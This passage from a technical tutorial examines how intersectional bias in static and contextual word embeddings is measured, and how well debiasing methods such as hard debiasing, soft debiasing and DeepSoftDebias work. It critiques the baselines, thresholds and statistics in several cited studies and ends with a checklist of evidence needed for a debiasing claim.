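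A vector learned for the whole phrase would avoid the problem. The Google News embedding has such a vector for "computer programmer". A researcher who has the training text can replace "Black woman" with a single token, "black_woman", and retrain the embedding. The new vector depends on the contexts where the phrase itself appears, but the phrase has to occur often enough for the vector to be stable.

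### First names that signal two groups

A first name such as "Aisha" can signal both race and gender, and it has a single vector. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, used such names to represent African American, European American and Mexican American women and men. They took most of their attribute words from a 2013 psychology study in which people wrote down stereotypes of these groups, then added some unrelated words to make a test set of 98.

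Their method for Black women has four steps:

1. For each attribute word, subtract its average cosine with another group's names from its average cosine with Black women's names, and divide by the standard deviation of the cosines.
2. Repeat this for the other groups, and keep the words that exceed a threshold in at least one comparison.
3. Compare the remaining words with women's names against men's, and with Black names against white names.
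4. Remove any word that exceeds the threshold in either comparison. The rest count as "emergent", meaning specific to Black women.

Anyone programming this should follow the description in words, because the formula in the paper's appendix removes nothing. The formula keeps a word if it passes any one of the comparisons in step 3, and these include comparing each group with itself, where no word exceeds the threshold.

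Guo and Caliskan tested the method on the GloVe embedding trained on web pages. The last column of the next table gives the accuracy of a program that flags no words.

| Group and type of stereotype | Correct words among the 98 | Reported accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women, all | 14 | 81.6% | 85.7% |
| Mexican American women, all | 13 | 82.7% | 86.7% |
| Black women, emergent | 9 | 84.7% | 90.8% |
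| Mexican American women, emergent | 6 | 65.3% | 93.9% |

The paper compares these accuracies with "random correct identification rates" of 6% to 14%, but those are just the shares of correct words in the test set. Accuracy also counts the words the program rightly leaves out, so a fairer baseline is a program that flags nothing, which is more accurate than the method in all four cases. Such a program finds no stereotypes, and the thresholds were chosen to accept some false alarms in order to find more correct words. But there were many false alarms. If the method found all six emergent stereotypes of Mexican American women, it must also have flagged 34 wrong words.

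The researchers also seem to have set the thresholds on the same 98 words they used for scoring, so the results would probably be worse on new words.

The "emergent" label doesn't show that an association is specific to the combination, either. In the second and third rows of the table of invented cosines, the cosine for Black women is 0.20 higher than for white men, while the race and gender gaps are each 0.10. If we ignore the division by the standard deviation, a threshold of 0.15 would mark "aggressive" as emergent in both rows. But in the second row, the association is only the sum of a racial and a gender leaning. The interaction distinguishes the two rows without a threshold.

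### What else names signal

Names signal more than race and gender. Lepori (2020), in *Unequal Representations*, cites research showing that how Black a name seems is related to education, and that "Black names" are not a uniform category. A gap between "Emily" and "Lakisha" could therefore partly reflect class. Names also signal age, which is why WEAT has a test that compares young and old people's names.

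Rarity is harder to detect because it affects the vectors themselves. It may explain why the Black names in Wolfe and colleagues' test were close to neither pleasant nor unpleasant words. Testers should match the groups on name frequency and, where records allow, on birth year and parents' education. The interaction also helps because it cancels anything that shifts the cosines of all Black names equally, though not a difference that affects only Black women's names.

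Names represent some combinations of groups better than others. Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, point out that names don't reveal sexual orientation, disability or body weight, and often don't reveal religion. "Mohammed" strongly suggests a Muslim man, but it also suggests an ethnic background, and no equally common name suggests a Christian man of the same background.

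### Comparing patterns of similarity

Lepori asked whether the supposedly general categories "female" and "Black" are closer to some of their members than to others. To compare Black and white women, the test has four steps:

1. Draw ten names of Black women, ten names of white women and ten female words.
2. Measure how dissimilar every pair of these 30 items is, using the rank correlation between their vectors.
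3. Compare the result with two ideal patterns. In one, the female words belong with the Black women's names and apart from the white women's names. In the other, it is the reverse.
4. Repeat with 100 samples, and test whether one pattern consistently fits better.

The next table gives the average fit of each pattern. All the differences were significant (p < 0.001).

| Vectors | Groups compared | Concept | Fit with first group | Fit with second group |
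|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, names | Black women, Black men | female | 0.375 | 0.176 |
| GloVe, names | Black women, white women | female | 0.091 | 0.669 |
| GloVe, names | Black women, Black men | Black | 0.174 | 0.298 |
| BERT, names | Black women, Black men | female | 0.116 | 0.323 |
| BERT, sentences | Black women, white women | female | 0.050 | 0.110 |
| BERT, sentences | Black women, Black men | Black | 0.253 | 0.289 |

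Lepori concludes that "female" is implicitly white in the embeddings and "Black" is implicitly male. If so, a MAC score for "women" mostly describes white women, and a score for "Black people" mostly describes Black men.

The two ideal patterns differ only for pairs that combine a name with a concept word. Which pattern fits better therefore depends only on which group's names rank closer to the concept words, so the test is a difference score based on ranks.

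It also has the same weaknesses as a difference score. If Black women's names are rarer than white women's in the Wikipedia and newswire text behind these GloVe vectors, they may be further from most ordinary words, including female ones. Comparing Black and white men's names with the same female words would test this. If the white names were closer again by a similar amount, the gap would concern Black names in general. The "Black" concept needs a check too, because it consists of "Black", "Africa" and ten country names, and newswire text about countries may mention men more often, whatever their race.

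The fourth row shows that names can be a very poor indicator of gender. BERT's vectors put Black men's names closer than Black women's names to the female words, so for BERT, Lepori replaced names with sentences such as "The Black woman is here". The test took the vector for "Black" from that sentence and the vector for "White" from the matching one. The remaining gaps are small, and the first could arise because "White" is closer than "Black" to words for people in any sentence. Repeating the test with "man" in place of "woman" would show whether that is the reason.

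Lepori warns that the method can only provide positive evidence, so finding no difference wouldn't show that an embedding is free of intersectional bias.

### Showing several dimensions together

Comparing the same attribute word with the identity words for every dimension avoids the problem of separate attribute lists. *WordBias* (Ghai, Hoque and Mueller, 2021), a visual tool for static embeddings, does this. According to Kocadag and colleagues, it uses cosine distance to measure how much closer a word is to one group than to another. A user can see, for instance, whether "terrorist" is associated more with Muslims and men than with other groups.

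The size of a word's leaning isn't directly comparable between dimensions, because words in general may lean more strongly on one dimension than on another. Percentiles help by comparing each leaning with those of the rest of the vocabulary. If "terrorist" leans towards Muslims more than 99% of the vocabulary does, but towards men more than only 60% does, its religious leaning is more unusual than its gender leaning.

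Charlesworth and colleagues used this approach to count the words that lean toward each combination of groups. They computed each word's difference scores for race, gender and class, then plotted two of the scores against each other. Plotting race against gender gives four quadrants, and a word that leans Black and female falls in the quadrant for Black women. The next table gives the percentage of words in each quadrant, for 143 occupations and 100 personality traits. FastText is another method for training static vectors.

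| Quadrant | Occupations, US workforce | Occupations, GloVe (web pages) | Traits, GloVe (web pages) | Traits, GloVe (Wikipedia) | Traits, fastText (Wikipedia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 48 | 59 | 59 | 46 | 40 |
| Black men | 10 | 12 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| White women | 37 | 20 | 30 | 21 | 24 |
| Black women | 5 | 9 | 5 | 23 | 21 |

In the workforce column, an occupation counts as white if its share of white workers exceeds its share of Black workers by more than 50 percentage points, so a "Black" occupation can have mostly white workers.

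Charlesworth and colleagues say the first two columns don't differ significantly (p = 0.06) and treat this as support for the method. However, their test statistic of 7.53 is the value you get by treating the percentages as counts out of 100 occupations. With the actual 143 occupations, the statistic is 10.8 and p is about 0.01, so the columns do differ significantly, mainly because GloVe puts far fewer occupations in white women's quadrant.

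Comparing individual occupations gives better support. GloVe's quadrant matched the workforce data for 57% of occupations, which the researchers report as no better than chance. Their statistics are consistent with a chance rate of 50%, which is too high for four quadrants. Shuffling GloVe's labels among the occupations would give about 37% agreement, so GloVe did better than chance. It did only modestly better than labeling every occupation "white men", which would give 48%. For occupations with a clear majority on both dimensions, agreement rose to 69% (95% confidence interval 53% to 82%).

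Workforce data can't be used to check the trait results, which depend heavily on the embedding. Black women's share of the traits is 5% in one embedding and 21% to 23% in the other two. The paper's abstract cites the 5% figure as evidence that English text rarely associates traits with Black women. The figure could also result from where the zero line falls, because if the white identity words are closer to all words than the Black identity words are, almost every trait falls on the white side.

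The researchers centred and rescaled the scores to spread the words more evenly, then compared the traits in each quadrant. In the GloVe vectors from web pages, 78% of the traits in the quadrant for rich white people were positive, compared with 21% for poor Black people. Class accounts for most of this gap, since 69% of the traits for rich Black people were positive, compared with 26% for poor white people.

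Crossing two separate scores can't detect an interaction, and Charlesworth and colleagues acknowledge that it may be the wrong approach if identities combine in more than an additive way. It can also place a word in the wrong group's quadrant. Suppose a word has cosines of 0.3 with Black women, 0.4 with Black men, 0.4 with white women and 0.1 with white men. On average, it leans Black by 0.1 and female by 0.1, so it counts as a word for Black women, although it is closer to Black men and white women.

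### Sentences in contextual models

A contextual model can process "Black woman" or "Muslim man" as a phrase, so the tester doesn't need names. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, put WEAT's words into short templates such as "This is a ..." and took the words' vectors from those sentences. Guo and Caliskan describe this work as using WEAT's existing attribute words to test for emergent bias about Black women.

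Templates keep the surrounding words constant, but they show only how a model represents a word in a few bare sentences. Guo and Caliskan instead took sentences from Reddit comments. They drew one random sentence for each word, computed a WEAT effect size, repeated this 10,000 times and combined the results into a weighted average. They found that Tan and Celis's results were individual points in wide distributions of effect sizes, and that some were not significant even where the combined result was.

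The next table compares some of the averages for four contextual models from 2018 and 2019.

| Test | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names, pleasant and unpleasant | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Science and arts, male and female | 0.33 | −0.07 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Black women's and white men's names, stereotypes of each | 1.24 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Mexican American women's and white men's names, emergent stereotypes of the women and stereotypes of the men | 1.51 | 0.86 | 0.16 | −0.32 |

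Guo and Caliskan conclude that intersectional biases are the strongest in all the models, but in GPT the science and arts test has a larger effect than any of the four intersectional tests. The comparison also favours the intersectional tests, because they contrast groups that differ in both race and gender and use stereotypes people had given for those groups, while the race test uses general words such as pleasant ones. A fair test would use the same attribute words for all four combinations of two races and two genders.

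The p-values don't help much, because they depend on how many times the researchers drew sentences. With 1,000 draws instead of 10,000, five results lost significance although the effect sizes barely changed.

The result also depends on how the tester extracts the vectors. Charlesworth and colleagues put combinations such as "rich Black woman" into BERT in three ways, changing the template or how they averaged the vectors, and Black women's share of the traits was 6%, 7% or 19%. Their procedure also averages over the other dimensions before it plots a word, which removes any association specific to a combination, even though the sentences name combinations. A tester looking for such associations should keep the four group averages separate and compute the interaction.

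### Scoring several dimensions after joint debiasing

Cheng, Kim and Liu (2022), in *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry*, tried to reduce gender, racial and religious bias together in Manzini and colleagues' Reddit vectors. For each type of bias, they found the main directions in which the groups differ. They looked for the single direction closest to all three sets of directions and removed it from the vectors. For comparison, they debiased the vectors for each type of bias in turn. The table shows the MAC scores.

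| Vectors | Gender | Race | Religion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.623 | 0.892 | 0.859 | 2.374 |
| Religion, then race, then gender | 0.656 | 0.888 | 0.937 | 2.481 |
| Race, then religion, then gender | 0.654 | 0.929 | 0.868 | 2.451 |
| Joint method | 0.703 | 0.914 | 0.917 | 2.534 |

Cheng and colleagues call the joint method the best because it has the highest total. But the total adds scores from three unrelated sets of words, so it depends on the choice of lists as much as on the debiasing. A different list of jobs, for example, could change the order. The joint method's total is 0.053 higher than the first sequence's, and gender accounts for 0.047 of that. The joint method scores lower than the first sequence on religion and lower than the second on race.

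None of these columns concerns intersectional groups. For those groups, the researchers calculated MAC scores from first names and the stereotypes in the 2013 psychology study, and the joint method again scored highest. These lists do contain words for Black women, but a rise in MAC can't show whether a stereotype of Black women is still closer to Black women's names than to white men's.

The removed direction also shows little sign of capturing intersectional bias. The researchers compared it with directions built from the names of the intersectional groups. It was more similar to them than the gender or race directions were, but most of the cosines were close to 0. The researchers attribute this partly to short name lists.

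In a separate test, they used the vectors in a program that detects toxic comments and measured how unevenly its errors fell on different groups. A score of 0 would mean the errors fell equally. After joint debiasing, the score fell from 1.27 to 1.22 for gender, but rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for race and from 0.37 to 0.39 for religion.

### Matching the method to the question

The right method depends on whether the claim is about several dimensions, words that lean in two directions, or one combination of groups.

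| Question | Method | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Is a word's leaning more unusual for gender, race or religion? | Difference scores side by side, as percentiles | Identity words of the same kind in each dimension |
| Which words lean both Black and female? | Two difference scores plotted against each other | A second embedding, and where neutral words fall |
| Is "female" closer to white women than to Black women? | A difference score or Lepori's test | The same comparison with men's names |
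| Is a stereotype specific to Black women? | The interaction, using names for all four groups | Frequency, age and class of the names |
| Is a stereotype specific to Muslim men? | The interaction, using phrases in a contextual model | Many natural sentences, and more than one way of extracting vectors |

Testing whether a static embedding associates a word with Muslim men in particular requires vectors trained on whole phrases, such as "muslim_man" and "christian_woman". A tester who has only a downloaded file without these vectors can show that the word leans Muslim and, separately, that it leans male.

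## Judging whether debiasing worked

Debiasing alters an embedding to remove associations between identity words and attribute words. Manzini and colleagues introduced MAC to check their own debiasing by scoring the same word lists before and after. This is a fairer use of MAC than ranking gender bias against race bias, because the word lists and training text stay the same. But the check only works if MAC is sensitive to what the debiasing method removes, and for the most common method it mostly isn't.

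### Hard and soft debiasing

Hard debiasing removes the gender part of a word's vector completely. The version that Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed has four steps:

1. Choose pairs of words that differ in gender by definition, such as "she–he". Subtract each pair's average vector from both of its words, which leaves only what separates them.
2. Find the direction along which these remainders vary most. This is the gender direction g, scaled to length 1.
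3. Neutralise every word that should have no gender, such as "nurse". Subtract its component along g, which is (w · g) g, and scale the result back to length 1.
4. Equalise pairs such as "grandmother–grandfather". Outside the gender direction, both words get the same average vector. Along it, they get equal and opposite components.

After equalising, "babysit" is exactly as close to "grandmother" as to "grandfather". But equalising also erases harmless differences, such as the use of "grandfather" as a verb in "grandfather a regulation", which "grandmother" doesn't share.

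The third step needs a list of words to leave alone. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to pick 218 gender-specific words, then trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million entries. The classifier's F-score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was only 0.63 in cross-validation, so the list probably has many mistakes. Debiasing then removes the gender from any gendered word the list omits and leaves the stereotype in any neutral word it wrongly includes.

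Manzini and colleagues extended the method to three or more groups by using sets such as "judaism", "christianity" and "islam" in place of pairs. They subtract each set's average, pool the remainders and keep the main directions. Three groups need more than one direction, because the equalising step can only place words at the two ends of a single direction, and two of the three religions would end up with the same vector.

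Soft debiasing looks for a matrix T that transforms all the vectors at once and minimises

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

where W holds all the word vectors, N the neutral ones and B the bias directions. The first term keeps the dot products between words as they were, and the second reduces the neutral words' components along the bias directions. A larger λ (lambda) removes more bias, and a very large one gives the same result as neutralising.

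Both teams set λ to 0.2, which is tiny for this formula because the first term sums over every pair of words and the second only over single words. If the vectors are spread evenly, the best T shrinks the gender part of each dot product by a fraction λ / (S + λ), where S is the sum of the squared gender components. With 26,377 words in 300 dimensions, S is about 88, so the gender part shrinks by about 0.2%. This may be why Bolukbasi and colleagues, who used those vectors, found soft debiasing less effective than hard.

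### The scores before and after

Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated their analogy test on the hard-debiased vectors, and the share of stereotyped pairs in the top 150 fell from 19% to 6%. For "he is to doctor as she is to ...", the answer changed from "nurse" to "physician".

Most of this fall follows from the method itself. Once "she" and "he" are an equalised pair, she − he points exactly along the gender direction. The difference between two neutralised words has no component along that direction, so their pair score is 0, and "sewing–carpentry" can't appear in the list whatever other stereotypes remain in the vectors. The remaining 6% must involve at least one word that the method left alone. The fall shows that the program implemented the formula correctly, but it isn't independent evidence that the stereotypes are gone.

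Manzini and colleagues used MAC on their Reddit vectors instead. The table gives their scores, with p-values in brackets.

| Identity dimension | Before | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.623 | 0.700 (3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰) | 0.747 (1.7 × 10⁻¹²) |
| Race | 0.892 | 0.925 (0.03) | 0.985 (0.00006) |
| Religion | 0.859 | 0.934 (1.5 × 10⁻⁶) | 0.894 (0.007) |

All six scores moved towards 1, and Manzini and colleagues conclude that debiasing reduced bias. The p-values come from a paired t-test on the average distances used to calculate each score. They show that the distances changed consistently, but a change to the whole embedding could easily cause that without affecting any stereotype.

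Measured by MAC, soft debiasing worked better than hard debiasing for gender and race, the reverse of what Bolukbasi and colleagues found with analogies. The difference in embeddings could explain the reversal, but the size of the change is also suspicious. With λ at 0.2, an exact solution should hardly move any cosine, yet the MAC score for race rose from 0.892 to 0.985. The search for the matrix T may have stopped before reaching the solution, or the code may weight the two terms differently from the formula. Scoring some harmless words would help show whether T had pushed all words apart.

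### Why MAC is a poor test of hard debiasing

Hard debiasing removes differences between groups, and MAC measures the closeness that groups share. Suppose an attribute word has an average cosine of x with an equalised pair. Let a be the word's component along the gender direction and m the component of the pair's midpoint. After hard debiasing, the average cosine is

(x − a × m) / √(1 − a²)

In space A from the invented examples, "he" and "she" lie on opposite sides of zero along the gender direction, so m is 0. "Engineer" has an average cosine of 0.3 with the pair and a gender component of about 0.3. Hard debiasing reduces its difference score from 0.2 to 0, which is a complete success by that measure. But its average cosine rises from 0.30 to 0.31, so MAC falls from 0.70 to 0.69, which is supposed to mean more bias.

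MAC can rise clearly only if the midpoints are off-centre and the attribute words lean to the same side. Midpoints can be off-centre in practice. In the Google News vectors, for example, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that "male" and "female" both lie on the female side. The rise in Manzini and colleagues' gender score may therefore reflect where the pairs lay more than how differently the embedding represented women and men. Schlender and Spanakis's results for religion, where MAC barely changed, fit this explanation.

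A difference score has the opposite problem. It is exactly 0 for any neutralised word and any equalised pair, so it can't show that debiasing failed. Manzini and colleagues' identity words come in the same pairs and threes that the method takes as input, so their test probably reused the words that the method had adjusted. A useful test needs identity words that weren't used in the debiasing.

### Harmless words moved too

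Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak examined the hard-debiased Reddit vectors with their control lists. The next table gives the share of word pairs whose cosine is outside the band they set around 0 for each dimension, before and after debiasing.

| Type of pair | Religion | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own group's stereotypes | 64% → 37% | 67% → 62% | 53% → 49% |
| Other groups' stereotypes | 57% → 37% | 61% → 64% | 47% → 49% |
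| Human control words | 45% → 41% | 33% → 45% | 13% → 8% |
| Neutral control words | 44% → 41% | 54% → 52% | 4% → 4% |

Debiasing looks most successful for religion, where the stereotypes moved much more than the control words did. For race, the largest change was in harmless words such as "breakfast" and "visitor", more of which ended up outside the band. For gender, the shares hardly changed, although the MAC score rose by 0.077. This is because, by the researchers' estimates, the average distances for jobs stereotyped as a gender's own and for those stereotyped as the other gender's shifted together and changed little relative to each other.

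They also looked at single identity words. After debiasing, stereotypes of other religions became closer to "christian" and "jew" than stereotypes of their own. For "muslim", they saw no improvement. They count these results against debiasing, but equalising should produce this pattern because it gives the three words the same cosine with every neutralised attribute. If "terrorist" stays close to "muslim", it must now be equally close to "christian" and "jew". Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the objection was to the unequal treatment of the religions or to the association itself.

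### Stereotyped words still cluster

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also affect how close neutral words are to each other. They ranked occupations along the direction from "football" to "softball", and "receptionist" was near the softball end. To estimate how much of a similarity comes from gender, they removed the gender direction from both words and measured how far their cosine fell. For "receptionist" and "softball", it fell by 67%. After hard debiasing, "infielder" and "major leaguer" replaced "receptionist" near the softball end, which is promising but is only one example.

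*Lipstick on a Pig* tested the idea on a larger scale by trying to recover each word's original gender leaning from two kinds of debiased vectors. One was the hard-debiased Google News embedding. The other was GN-GloVe, which Zhao and colleagues trained to store gender in a single number of each vector so that a user can delete it.

| Test | Google News, before → after | GloVe → GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|
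| Sorting the 1,000 most gendered words into two clusters | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Classifying 4,000 words after training on 1,000 others | 98.3% → 88.9% | 98.7% → 96.5% |
| Correlation between a profession's leaning and its number of male-leaning neighbours | 0.75 → 0.61 | 0.82 → 0.79 |

Guessing would score about 50% on the first two tests. After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Manzini and colleagues repeated the neighbour test on their own vectors and also found that removing the bias directions wasn't enough, although removing more directions weakened the pattern.

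Schröder and colleagues don't accept these results as evidence against cosine-based measures, because incomplete debiasing or the words' topics could also explain the clusters. *Lipstick on a Pig* itself provides evidence that the debiasing was incomplete. It reports WEAT tests on the hard-debiased vectors, with first names in place of pronouns, that still found significant associations for career and family (p near 0), mathematics and arts (p = 0.00016) and science and arts (p = 0.047). WEAT is a cosine-based measure, and it detected the remaining bias when the identity words came from outside the equalised pairs.

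The second explanation is harder to rule out. The 500 most female words include "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the 500 most male ones include "training_camp" and "journeyman", so a program could separate many of them by recognising topics such as clothing and sport. A useful control would repeat the whole procedure with a direction unrelated to social groups, such as the one from "winter" to "summer". If the words at its two ends still clustered with 90% accuracy after that direction was removed, the 92.5% for gender would mostly reflect how embeddings store topics.

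### MAC on language-model embeddings

In *From Prejudice to Parity* (2024), Rakshit, Singh and colleagues applied MAC to vectors from much larger models, including Llama 3. Their method, DeepSoftDebias, replaces the matrix T of soft debiasing with a small neural network. The table gives some of the paper's scores.

| Model and dimension | MAC before | Soft debiasing | DeepSoftDebias |
|---|---|---|---|
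| RoBERTa, gender | 0.025 | 0.195 | 0.890 |
| RoBERTa, race | 0.025 | 0.205 | 0.863 |
| RoBERTa, religion | 0.025 | 0.209 | 0.936 |
| BERT (large), gender | 0.343 | 0.734 | 0.917 |
| Gemma 7B, gender | 0.540 | 0.160 | 0.908 |
| Llama 3 8B, gender | 0.254 | not given | 0.939 |

Rakshit and colleagues treat the rise towards 1 as proof that their method reduces bias. But before debiasing, RoBERTa scores 0.025 for gender, race and religion alike, even though each uses different words, so the score can't be specific to any of them. It reflects anisotropy, which gives even random words a score of about 0.05 in RoBERTa. Ono and colleagues' whitening raised the score for random words to at least 0.96 without using any information about social groups, so whitening might look like a better debiasing method than DeepSoftDebias when judged by MAC.

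DeepSoftDebias may even work partly as whitening. The paper's text describes the same loss as for soft debiasing, but the first term in the printed algorithm no longer contains the original vectors. That term only pushes the network's output to vary equally in every direction, which would raise MAC for any words. The Gemma result also suggests this, because soft debiasing lowered its score from 0.540 to 0.160, far too large a change to come from removing a few bias directions.

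The researchers also used two sets of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, where a score of 50 means no preference for either kind. DeepSoftDebias scored between 49.8 and 52.6, closer to 50 than almost all the other methods' scores, which ran from about 45 to 68. These scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because vectors with no meaning at all would score about 50. The researchers report results from different models for different types of bias, such as Mamba 2.8B for gender and Llama 3 8B for race on StereoSet. On CrowS-Pairs they compared averaged word vectors, so the score doesn't measure which sentence the language model itself would prefer.

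Their check on ordinary language tasks is therefore important, because it could show that the vectors still carry meaning. Performance stayed within about 2% to 4% of the original. Bolukbasi and colleagues had found even smaller changes after hard debiasing. For example, the score on one set of word similarities fell from 54.5 to 54.1. Manzini and colleagues' results for such tasks are less reliable. They report that hard religious debiasing raised the F-score for finding names in text by 0.0103, from 0.9971, which would make it 1.0074, above the maximum possible F-score of 1.

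### Does a better score mean a fairer application?

Those checks on ordinary tasks don't measure fairness. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT scores predict how unfairly a finished program behaves. They trained word2vec and fastText vectors, then made many versions of them, some less biased and some more, by either removing selected sentences from the training text or moving the vectors directly, for example pushing "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst".

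They then built two kinds of program on each version. The first works out whom a pronoun refers to, as in "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming," and is biased if it makes more mistakes when the farmer is a woman. The second detects hate speech in English or Spanish tweets, and is biased if it works better for tweets about one group than another. Across hundreds of trained models, the programs' bias had a moderately high correlation with WEAT in a few conditions, and no correlation or a negative one in most. The researchers advise developers to test the application itself for bias.

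Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, object that the two sides of that comparison often measured different biases. For instance, one WEAT list concerned mathematics and the arts, while the pronoun test concerned jobs. They repeated the experiment with words from the application's own test data. For the pronoun program, they used the stereotyped jobs in its test sentences, along with "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they calculated which words were unusually common in hateful tweets and in tweets about each group, then chose from the top candidates by hand. They added a comparison of tweets that a language model classed as white-sounding or African-American-sounding.

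With matched words, bias in the embeddings correlated moderately to highly with some measures of application bias and little or not at all with others. Matching the lists is therefore necessary but not sufficient for predicting application bias, and a developer can't tell in advance whether the correlation will hold. One likely reason for the weak correlations is that the application also learns from its own training data, which can reintroduce stereotypes removed from the vectors.

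Neither study settles the question for MAC or hard debiasing. Both used WEAT, and Katô and Miyao added a classifier-based measure. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left out methods that remove a gender direction because they expected these to improve WEAT scores without changing the application's behavior. Cheng and colleagues' test on a toxic-comment detector is a more direct comparison, although it covers only one program. Joint debiasing raised all three MAC scores but made the detector fairer only for gender, and only slightly.

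### The minimum evidence for a debiasing claim

A claim that debiasing removed a stereotype from the vectors requires the first four items below, and a claim that it made a product fairer also requires the fifth.

1. Difference scores before and after, for identity words that the method did not adjust. If it used pronouns, test it with first names.
2. The same scores for control words, along with the average cosine of random words. The stereotypes should move much more than the controls.
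3. A clustering or classification test on words from a single field, such as medical jobs, with an unrelated direction as a control.
4. A check that the vectors still work, such as a comparison with people's ratings of word similarity.
5. Error rates for each group in the application itself, from several training runs with the original vectors and several with the debiased ones.
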